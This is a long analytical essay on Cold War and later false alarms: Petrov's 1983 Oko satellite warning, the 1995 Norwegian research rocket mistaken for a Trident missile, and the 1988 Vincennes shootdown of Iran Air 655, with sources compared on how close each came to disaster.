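Petrov distrusted Oko because he had worked on it. This was a good reason to ask for more evidence before believing the computer, but an unreliable satellite can still detect a real launch. If he had relied on distrust alone, he would have dismissed a real attack as well.

Petrov's suspicion of the reliability rating was more specific. Chatham House reports that he first became suspicious because the console showed a 3, the highest rating, which the system should not have been technically able to reach in those conditions. Someone who knew less about the software would probably have found the 3 convincing. This reason for doubt did not depend on the number of missiles, so it would have been equally strong whether the system reported one or five hundred. It would have misled him only if a real launch could also have produced an unexpectedly high rating.

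The lack of visual confirmation was probably Petrov's best evidence. The picture bypassed the program that had made the mistake, and it could have contradicted a report of any number of missiles. In a small real attack, its usefulness would have depended on whether an operator could reliably spot one or two flames. The picture was still a weaker check than American officers had in November 1979 and June 1980, because it came from the same satellite as the alarm. Infrared and visible light are also similar enough that glare might affect both, so comparing them would not have met the American standard of dual phenomenology.

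Petrov gave conflicting accounts of how he used the picture. PIR Center points out that in some interviews he said he had been forbidden to use what the monitor operators told him, and in others he said their failure to confirm the launch had helped him decide. Both accounts could be true if he ignored the rule.

According to Russia Matters, Petrov also cited the absence of any sign of attack on the ground-based radars, but this is the least convincing of his reasons. These radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, which would have left Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes before impact. Two to five minutes after a launch from Montana, they would have shown nothing even if the attack was real. The Soviet Union had also built over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and could in principle detect a launch on American territory at once.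 According to Podvig, these performed so badly that they had no significant role in the warning system. The lack of radar signals could therefore have reassured Petrov only after he had made his report.

### Even odds

Petrov told TIME, in an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, "I thought the chances were 50-50 that the warnings were real." He added that he "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war". Forden and colleagues describe his decision as largely a guess.

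If Petrov really thought the odds were even, he reported much more confidence than he felt, since he told his superiors that the alarm was false, not that it might be. His remark about a world war explains why he did so. He was judging which mistake would be worse, and that reason would have been just as good if the missiles had been real. The remark also assumes that confirming the warning might have led to war, which is the most disputed part of the story.

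Petrov then had to wait. "Twenty-three minutes later I realised that nothing had happened," he recalled in an interview quoted in Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021). By then the radars should have been tracking any real missiles for several minutes. The wait settled the question, but an officer who waited that long during a real attack would have left the leadership only a few minutes to respond.

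### What Petrov was supposed to do

In the popular version, Petrov disobeyed orders and kept the alarm from Moscow. The Arms Control Association writes that he later said he had defied standard military protocol and refused to pass on the alert. Forden also writes that he refused to send it to his superiors.

Podvig, who used Hoffman's 2006 interview with Petrov, writes instead that Petrov called the command post of the early-warning army, which ran the satellites and radars, and reported that he judged the alarm to be false. This is consistent with what Petrov told TASS about calling his command.

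Sources disagree on whether giving an assessment was part of Petrov's job. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had to validate the satellites' warnings before forwarding them. PIR Center argues that analysis was outside his duties and that he had only to report the alarm to a higher centre, which would compare it with data from other sensors. Both may be partly right, since he could have been required to report every alarm to superiors who still wanted his opinion. His own account suggests that they did, as he remembered superiors calling him for more information. In either case, contradicting the computer took courage, because Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment, and the computer had given this warning its top rating.

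Petrov probably could not have kept the alarm to himself. Russia Matters states as fact that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, the central command of the Soviet armed forces. In 2000, Forden, Podvig and Postol said only that this was possible. By 2025, Podvig thought the alarm had apparently gone through the whole chain automatically, with Petrov's assessment following.

PIR Center's main witness, the retired general Vasily Lata, goes much further. In written answers in 2020, he said that Oko was still in trial operation and had no connection to the system that controlled the nuclear forces. If so, the alarm could hardly have been dangerous. But his claim conflicts with Oko's formal acceptance nine months earlier, and with Podvig's evidence that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. It may reflect how officers regarded Oko in 1983 more than the system's official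 status.

### Who else could have stopped it

Three command posts stood between Petrov's centre and the political leadership. The early-warning army's post received his report and could compare it with radar data. It sent its own assessment to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which would pass any warning to the General Staff. Only the General Staff could begin the procedure for using nuclear weapons.

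An earlier false alarm occurred on 13 January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the live computer in training mode to show a visiting senior party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command post, including the General Staff's. Podvig reports that the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. There was another false alarm in March 1979, when the system treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real one. Neither alarm started the procedure for retaliation.

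The 1978 alarm supports Podvig's view that someone above Petrov would have recognised the mistake. But the 1978 mistake was recognised only seven minutes before the expected impact, even though the false data came from the army's own training program. Seven minutes leaves very little time for a government that intends to fire before the warheads arrive.

Petrov's superiors probably didn't know his software as well as he did, so the 3 on the console would have meant less to them, but they could have waited for the radars. His understanding of the system let him reach in a few minutes a conclusion that they might have needed 15 or 20 minutes to reach without him.

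Soviet officers were used to faulty equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet ICBMs. One division put its missiles on alert, but all the other command posts recognised the order as an error and did not carry it out, which is a good record for human judgment.

### Whether retaliation would have followed

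If the General Staff had believed the warning, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Together they could have sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command, using portable terminals or their equivalents at command posts. In peacetime, the Soviet system was physically unable to carry a launch order to the missiles. The preliminary command would have made this possible without launching any missiles. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

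(Portable terminals may not yet have been available to every leader in 1983. The Cheget, the best-known of them, comes up again in the alarm of 1995.)

Podvig concludes that the worst plausible result of the September alarm was a preliminary command, and that the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. His argument depends on Soviet strategy. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners rejected launch on warning in favour of absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. They believed that American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and assumed that quite small surviving forces would be sufficient. In one Soviet document, the military expected to lose about 85 percent of its mobile missile launchers and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

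Another reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars near the United States to match the American ones in Greenland and England, so its own would detect an attack late. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in 2000 that Oko was meant to extend the warning from 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Podvig now argues that the satellites did not give leaders more time to decide. Both claims can be true if the leaders would not act until radar had confirmed the satellites' report. Oko could then alert them sooner to a possible attack, but their decision window would still start when the radars detected it.

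By 1983 the Soviet Union had begun to prepare for what Podvig calls launch from under attack. This meant firing after the first warheads had exploded and while others were still on their way, unlike the American option with a similar name. A false alarm produces no explosions, so it could not have met that condition either.

Blair disagreed, and thought Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if told that an attack was under way and given a couple of minutes to respond. Podvig himself accepts that the command system technically allowed launch on warning. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had helped set up RYaN when he was head of the KGB because he took the possibility of an American first strike seriously. Fear of such a strike could have led him to depart from the usual procedure.

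Podvig's case is much stronger for the alarm that actually happened. Firing would have required several people to agree to break with established strategy because a new satellite system had reported five missiles, while the radars showed nothing. He found no evidence that the General Staff even considered acting. His case is weaker for a false alarm showing hundreds of missiles, because the leaders would have had more reason to fear for their forces and less reason to dismiss the report. Even a preliminary command would have been serious, because it would have removed a major safeguard during a very tense autumn.

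### Three accounts and two witnesses

The alarm was secret until 1993, when Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described it in a Russian military history journal. Petrov then began to give interviews. Hoffman spoke to him in January 2006 and published his book in 2009. Podvig helped Hoffman with some of the materials and later wrote his own assessment.

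These accounts agree on the main events, but they confirm one another less than their number suggests because they rest on two witnesses, Petrov and his former commander, Votintsev. Podvig relies on Hoffman's interview with Petrov for what happened in the bunker and on Votintsev for the inquiry. Petrov is the only source for the reasons behind his decision.

The three also focus on different things. In the parts that Podvig cites, Votintsev deals with the faulty system and the official response to it. Hoffman tells the story from Petrov's point of view and places him at "a critical point in the chain of command", below superiors who would report to the General Staff, which would consult Andropov about retaliation. Podvig accepts this chain and Petrov's account of the night, but he draws the opposite lesson, that the number of people above Petrov would have kept one mistaken report from starting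 a war.

No official record is available to settle the details, and Podvig describes documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent. A semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July 1983. That date is probably a mistake, but if it were correct, it would conflict with the explanation based on reflected sunlight, which needs a date near the equinox.

Some details changed between Petrov's interviews. He described a red button at the control post, under a sealed metal cover and with no wires attached, but Lata says there was never any such button. PIR Center takes the inconsistencies as proof that Petrov embellished an ordinary event. That conclusion is too strong, since people often misremember details after 20 years, and the defence ministry did not treat the event as ordinary.

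### Praise, an inquiry and a reprimand

Petrov remembered that Votintsev praised him at first. Then a high-level commission investigated and reported to the defence minister, who reportedly spoke sternly to Oko's chief designer. Petrov told TIME that the investigation lasted six months.

The investigators pressed Petrov about why he had not written down events as they happened. Sweeney (2022), citing the BBC, reports in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. An incomplete log was a failing, since the investigators needed to know exactly what the console had shown and when. But Petrov had only a few minutes to check the system, speak to his superiors and decide.

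Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, he thought they tried to blame human error so that nobody would have to admit the system had gone into service too early. In 2004 he gave a similar reason for never receiving an official reward. If the army had decorated him, he said, "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the eminent scientists who had spent billions on Oko. The commission reportedly blamed the software, which does not fit a simple cover-up. Individual investigators may still have treated him unfairly before the commission reached that finding.

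It is just as unclear why Petrov left the army. According to PIR Center, he at different times blamed his wife's health, the logbook and the search for a scapegoat. The article itself says the army discharged him for revealing the incident without permission, but it offers no evidence, and it also says the story first became public through Votintsev.

Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out reflections better. From 1984, the satellite over the Atlantic also gave officers a second view for comparison, which Petrov had not had.

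## January 1995: the Norwegian research rocket

Shortly before sunrise on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. As with the Mount Hebo track and the Kuril launches, the alarm came from a real object. The radar measured the rocket's position and speed correctly, but its crew didn't know that Norway had told Moscow about the launch a month before.

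The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes him alongside several Russian accounts that treat the incident as minor. Russia has never released the official details.

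### A rocket that climbed like a Trident

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a 21-metre, four-stage model made by the Canadian company Bristol Aerospace. In February 1995, The Independent reported that it had lifted off at 06:24 GMT and sent back scientific data throughout its flight, and that its last part had fallen into the sea off Spitsbergen as planned. "Until the phone started ringing we were all very happy," an official at the range told the newspaper.

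The rocket's fourth stage burned out 93 seconds after launch, according to RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018). The rocket then coasted nearly straight up to a peak that EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, gives as 1,453 km.

Scientists at Andøya had launched 607 rockets since 1962, but this one was much bigger than its predecessors. *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar measured position and speed, and that the rocket was very similar in both to the Trident II, an American submarine-launched ballistic missile. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) compares the two rockets' size, but the radar had too little resolution to measure a rocket stage and so could not have detected that similarity.

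Forden and colleagues compared the rocket with a Trident missile stage by stage. The first two stages dropped away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage had about the speed and height of a Trident flying on its second-stage motor. Then the rocket ejected its nosecone, again at a height and speed typical of a Trident. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this combination.

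The rocket could look threatening even though it was heading north, away from Russia, because its path crossed the route that ICBMs from the main American missile fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could blind Russian radars, leaving them unable to count the ICBMs that followed or to detect Trident missiles coming from the North Atlantic. Russian military writers have described such an explosion as one way an American attack might begin.

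The rocket's launch location made it more alarming. Blair told Frontline's *russian roulette* that the Russian military always took an unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously, because Trident submarines sometimes patrolled there. Forden and colleagues estimated that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected them.

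Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning forces, said the rocket could have flown 3,500 km on a more efficient path. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. On a flat Earth without air, a rocket that can climb straight up to a height *h* can travel 2*h* if fired at 45 degrees, or about 2,900 km for this one. Moscow is about 1,850 km from Andøya, so the rocket was powerful enough to reach it, and only its steep, northward path showed that it was going somewhere else.

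### Where the notice stopped

The American-Soviet agreement of 1988 on announcing ballistic missile launches did not cover a scientific rocket, so Norway announced this one by letter. Chatham House reports that the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December 1994. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket should fall, and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. (The Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted a Norwegian captain who dated the notice to 14 December.)

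In many later accounts, the letter was lost before any Russian official could read it. Pat Roberts, an American senator, claimed that it had been lost in the mail. Statements from the days after the launch contradict this. On 26 January the Russian Foreign Ministry assured Norway's ambassador that the Russian embassy had received the note and that the information had gone to the appropriate departments, the Norwegian embassy's press aide said in Moscow 2x2 Television's *TV Interview with Norwegian Official on Rocket Launch* (1995). The following Monday, Yury Fokin, a department head at the Foreign Ministry, said the ministry had informed the Defence Ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*.

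Fokin was shifting the blame from his own ministry to another. Chatham House also quotes the opposite claim, that an error at the Foreign Ministry kept the notice from every part of the military. Fokin's version is more specific, and the Defence Ministry could have checked his dates. If he was right, the notice reached the Defence Ministry but not the radar crews.

Even a crew that had the letter would still have had to match the rocket to it. The launch depended on the weather, so the letter could give only a 27-day window. Podvig suggests that the rocket's size also contributed to the confusion. More than 600 smaller rockets had already been launched from Andøya, so another notice gave little reason to expect one that flew like a Trident. Still, an officer who knew that a civilian rocket was due from that site, and where it should land, could have checked the track against the letter within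 a few minutes.

### What happened in Russia

The radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in north-western Russia, had the rocket in its field of view. Sokolov recalled that a duty officer reported a ballistic missile launched from Norwegian territory. According to Nikolay Devyanin, a specialist on the warning system quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the crew had no time to consult their superiors and followed their instructions and drills. An officer risked much less by reporting a harmless rocket than by ignoring a missile, and the crew didn't want to be blamed for another intrusion like that of Mathias Rust, the German teenager who had flown past Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square.

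The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* gives the fullest version of what followed. In this version, the warning reaches a general on duty through a terminal called Krokus, and he decides to send the alert to the highest level. All three Chegets then go off, alerting Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff. The three men confer and watch the track on their terminals, and a signal goes out to the strategic forces to raise their readiness.

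Other writers disagree about that last step. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports, without giving a source, that submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for a nuclear response. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch teams at missile bases. The former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there was "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", which could fit either version.

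The reported times are even less certain. In February 1998 the American television programme *60 Minutes* claimed that Yeltsin and his aides had been barely two minutes from ordering a strike, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Near nuclear strike on US revealed* (1998). The table lists the various times given, some of which seem to count from the launch and others from the alert.

| Time | Reported event | Basis |
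|---|---|---|
| 06:24 GMT | The rocket lifts off | Press report within weeks; Podvig gives the same time |
| "Within minutes" | Yeltsin receives the Cheget | Later accounts, without a record |
| About 8 minutes | Russian officers realise their mistake | Federation of American Scientists, without a source |
| About 10 minutes | Deadline for deciding on a response | The same page and Smithsonian magazine, without a source |
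| After about 10 minutes of tracking | The alert ends | Forden and colleagues, from later reports |
| 24 minutes | The rocket falls into the sea | Smithsonian magazine, without a source |
| About 30 minutes | The crisis is over | Unnamed participants, in a Russian newspaper in 2020 |

Only the launch time is well supported by sources from the period. The 24-minute flight is plausible, since an object launched almost straight up to 1,453 km takes about 11 minutes to reach that height and about as long to fall back. The same calculation is consistent with Forden and colleagues' remark that the rocket would have been close to its peak after ten minutes of tracking, but it cannot show that the alert ended then.

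The "two minutes" claim has the weakest basis. It depends on an unsourced time for the end of the alert and on a fixed deadline of ten minutes. Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate for Tridents already flying from the Atlantic to Moscow, but this rocket was not headed there. If it had been a blinding shot, the deadline would have depended on when the rest of the attack began, which nobody could have determined from the radar.

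### How the officers could tell

Officers at the early-warning station told the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that they had resolved the matter quickly. One said the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and so "required no extraordinary actions on our part". They could plausibly have predicted the landing point quickly, because the motors had stopped by the end of the second minute and a few minutes of tracking a coasting object should have been enough to show that it would fall into the Arctic Ocean.

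But a blinding shot would also have headed away from Russia, and its warhead would have exploded long before it could land, so the officers needed other evidence to dismiss that possibility. Forden and colleagues think this evidence came from the satellites, which were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches. A blinding shot would make little sense if no ICBMs were following it. The satellites could not detect Tridents fired from the oceans, though, which may be why the Russians kept tracking the rocket until it was near its peak.

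This reconstruction is an inference from what the satellites could do, since nobody has published what the officers saw on their screens. If it is right, the alarm took about ten minutes to resolve, longer than the one in November 1979. The extra minutes helped because the rocket kept climbing and nothing exploded or followed it. The letter from Norway could have resolved the alarm almost at once.

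The radar correctly tracked the rocket, and the satellites correctly showed no missiles from the United States. Calling the rocket a combat missile was a mistake, but the measurements behind it were accurate and would also have fitted a Trident. The Federation of American Scientists' description of the incident as a "major malfunction" of the early-warning system is therefore misleading.

The public confusion lasted longer than the alert. Later that day the Russian news agency Interfax, citing a Defence Ministry source, reported that the missile defence system had intercepted a missile. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. By then the report had briefly moved the dollar against the Deutsche mark, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. Even after everyone knew the report was false, unnamed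 defence officials told Interfax that it was too early to say whether the launch had been a test of Russia's radars.

### What the Cheget does

The Cheget is a portable terminal on a secure network that connects the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They can use it to confer and to send the preliminary command. People often describe it as the nuclear button, and Yeltsin himself spoke of a suitcase "with the button", but the preliminary command, as in 1983, would not itself launch anything.

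Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served in the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote in 2003 that it was wrong to equate the Cheget with a button, because no missile could be launched without the military, starting with the crews at the General Staff's command posts. Specialists still disagree on whether an order requires all three terminals or only one. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the General Staff has direct access to the launch codes and could fire without permission from politicians, in which case a launch would not strictly require the Cheget.

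The preliminary command does, however, authorise at least one reserve command post to order retaliation, but only if that post detects nuclear explosions and establishes that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Podvig knows of no account in which anyone sent the preliminary command in January 1995.

### Did Yeltsin use it?

Yeltsin himself said he had linked up instantly with the defence minister and the generals he needed, "and we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". He described a conference call and did not say anyone had proposed a strike. The quoted claim cannot be literally true, because the radar could not detect the start of the flight and the alert then had to reach him.

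Podvig has become more doubtful about the claim. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. In 2025 he wrote that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system had confirmed that the terminals were active that day. He also cited some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the next day.

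That evidence is a message Blair sent him in 2014. Blair had spent decades warning about launch on warning, so he had no obvious reason to make the incident look harmless. The demonstration would have had to take place on 26 January before Yeltsin spoke about the briefcase that day, which is tight but not impossible.

Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and a reporter for the newspaper *Kommersant* wrote that week that the rocket had let him remind the world of his "half-forgotten" briefcase. AFP's *Secretary General of NATO Says Moscow Might be Exaggerating Norwegian Rocket Launch* (1995) reported that Willy Claes, the head of NATO, suspected somebody in Moscow of promoting the story for internal political reasons. *Izvestia* later reported that the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over parts of the warning system, and that the incident gave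 the officers who ran the system a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were.

These motives don't prove that Yeltsin invented the story, because a president who had really used the Cheget would have had the same reasons to mention it. The lack of confirmation is better evidence against him, though Sokov's version suggests the story could be partly true. Sokov wrote that the alert reached the briefcase automatically and ended within minutes, which could have happened before Yeltsin did anything.

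### How close it came to a launch

Pry bases his judgment on the claims that a leader had opened his nuclear briefcase in response to what he believed was a real threat, and that he could have ordered a launch immediately. The first claim is disputed. The second is wrong according to Podvig's account of the procedure, because the leaders could have sent only the preliminary command, after which the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions.

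In 2013 Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control advocate, went further than Pry and wrote that "we believe" Yeltsin's senior officers advised him that he had to launch. The quotations Russia Matters collected include no Russian witness who supports this claim. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Defence Ministry research institute, said he had seen no danger, "none at all". Podvig rated the incident three out of ten and thought there had been far more serious ones during the Cold War.

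The best argument for Podvig's view is that the radar detected only one missile. The Russian system distinguishes between alarms for a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. Podvig cites a former Soviet official who said the leadership might not have retaliated against one missile, or even one nuclear explosion, because it would have assumed an accident.

Russia's geography also made a quick launch impractical. According to *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006), in most attacks the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not detect an attack until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not confirm it until 15 to 17 minutes before, or only ten. Podvig concluded that Russian forces could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime. They could attempt it, but would have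 little or no time to deliberate unless they already expected an attack.

Relations in January 1995 gave Russian leaders no reason to expect an attack. During 1994 Russia had agreed with both the United States and Britain to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Wright argues that the same coincidence could have been much more dangerous in a crisis. Podvig's reasoning supports this, because he thought a crisis was when Russia might use launch on warning. But in even the most alarming accounts of the 1995 incident, Russian leaders watched the rocket's track and then stood down.

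Russia's published doctrine has since moved closer to launch on warning. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government added data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons as another ground for nuclear use. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone. But he thinks it may also be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

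### Launch notices since 1995

Norway updated its notification procedures after the incident. The Jamestown Foundation mentions a later launch that Norway had again announced to Russia beforehand. But when Chatham House reviewed the case more than 25 years after the 1995 launch, Norway and Russia still had no equivalent of the centres in Washington and Moscow through which the American and Russian governments exchange launch notices.

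In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where each side could see early-warning information from the other, but by 2006 they had not put the agreement into practice. Podvig thought such a centre would probably have helped to identify the rocket in 1995. He doubted its value in a serious crisis, when each side would have reasons to distrust the other's data and a launch that appeared in only one side's data might create new suspicion.

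Advance notices avoid part of that problem because the recipient has days or weeks to ask questions before the launch. However, they depend on every office in the chain passing them on.

### Russia's warning network after the Soviet collapse

In January 1995 Russia still had a full set of nine Oko satellites, by Forden and colleagues' count, as well as several in geostationary orbit. By 2000 most of the Oko satellites had failed or were drifting, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Russia had also lost a radar in Latvia, built to watch for an attack from the Atlantic, when the Soviet Union broke up, and no radar covered one of the approaches from the Pacific.

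The command system was also deteriorating. In January 1997 Defence Minister Igor Rodionov wrote to Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee that the control systems were reliable. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the briefcases were falling into disrepair.

In 2004 Podvig counted three working Russian warning satellites. A complete system would have had ten, and reliable coverage needed at least five. Russia also had only three modern phased-array radars in operation, including one in Azerbaijan and one in Belarus, and had to fill the gaps with models from the early 1970s.

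The last Oko satellites had stopped working by early 2015, leaving Russia with no working early-warning satellites for a time. It launched the first of a new series that November. Russia has also built new radars on its own territory. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of these at Armavir, in southern Russia, which faces south rather than towards the paths of American ICBMs.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous such gaps are. Forden and colleagues warned in 2000 that if a similar rocket flew then, Russian leaders would have far less information than in 1995, because they could no longer count on the satellites to show that no missiles had been launched from the American missile fields. Podvig argued, by contrast, that officers who know their system is poor are less likely to believe a false alarm, and that repairing it could give them more confidence in it than it deserved. In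 his view, a loss of coverage makes an accident more likely only if the loss is sudden and unexpected, or goes unnoticed until an attack seems to be under way.

Podvig's argument works best for an alarm like Petrov's, where doubting the equipment led to the right answer. It works less well for the Norwegian rocket. The radar tracked the rocket correctly, so distrusting it would not have identified the rocket. The officers needed a second source to show that nothing else was coming. The decline Podvig described was also slow enough for the military to adjust its procedures, whereas drones can damage a radar overnight, although the crew would at least know about it immediately.

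## 1988 and 2003: crews who fired on a mistaken identification

Nobody fired a missile in any of the nuclear alarms, so those cases alone cannot show how often people misjudge a warning. Air-defence crews also have minutes or less to decide what a display means, and some have fired on aircraft they had misidentified. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

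### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers and displays so that a ship can follow many targets at once. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, was turning the ship hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire at the gunboats.

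Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for the U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), relies heavily on the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's track and the buttons that operators pressed.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded range and altitude | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
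| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its regional command that it will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 nautical miles, above 11,000 feet | Shortly afterwards, Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
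| 06:54:05 | About 12 nautical miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 nautical miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The airliner was climbing throughout its flight, stayed inside its assigned corridor, and flew no faster than about 385 knots. Several of the ship's crew remembered an aircraft descending towards them at about 7,800 feet and 450 knots.

By Fogarty's count, Rogers first heard of a possible threat three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was close to ten miles away.

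### How an airliner became an F-14

The identification depended on a transponder, a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. All aircraft can answer in Mode III, and Flight 655 did so throughout. But about three minutes after take-off, the operator responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes contain no such reply from the airliner.

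According to Fogarty, the operator selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his console collected transponder replies stayed in place unless he moved it by hand. The console was therefore still collecting replies from Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground probably produced the code. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry a signal that far.

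The crew had little reason to doubt him, because they had been suspicious from the start. Regional orders labelled every aircraft flying out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf area. Crist later had the order corrected. The operator checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the possibility.

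The pilot also did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty thought he was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the international distress frequency. The warnings were also ambiguous, and some of those on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". The crew took the silence as a sign that the aircraft was hostile, though a pilot who had not heard the calls would also have been silent.

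The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft on his displays and decided it was not a threat. His ship, about 18 miles to the east, recorded the aircraft climbing to about 11,000 feet. He considered that it would not pass close to him, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that it was emitting no military radar signals, and that earlier flights had been harmless. Men in his operations room had identified it as an Iranian civil flight. They remembered reporting this to an officer, who did not remember hearing it. Fogarty's minute-by-minute timeline includes no message from the Sides disputing the identification, though the ship was by then under Rogers's tactical command. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was flying towards his ship but would only pass the Sides.

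### A climb reported as a descent

The reports of falling altitude came mainly from a petty officer who kept the rest of the team informed about aircraft, though his own console showed the altitude rising. He spoke up in every gap on the internal voice circuit because he feared the officers were forgetting the aircraft during the gun battle, and towards the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached the same conclusion independently.

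A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that this was "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced of what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort data that do not fit. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. The crew also remembered USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit in 1987. Petrov, too, judged his display by what he expected an attack to look like, but his expectation happened to lead him to the right answer.

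The idea is easy to apply after the fact, and the two specialists reached Bahrain only after the formal hearings were over. Still, nearly all the crew's errors made the aircraft look more dangerous. They misidentified its type, overestimated its speed, underestimated its altitude and thought it was descending when it was climbing. If the crew had misread numbers at random, some of the errors should have made it look safer.

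Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the altitude reports. The petty officer may have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would sound like a descent. The aircraft did reach the 7,800 feet that one supervisor remembered, but only 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling into the sea.

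The timeline suggests another possible source of confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed the number to 4131 to match the Sides. Three minutes later the British ship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes who had earlier followed the airliner as 4474 called up that number again for five seconds and got an aircraft flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed several crew members remembered for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion from someone looking up the old number, which could explain at least the speed.

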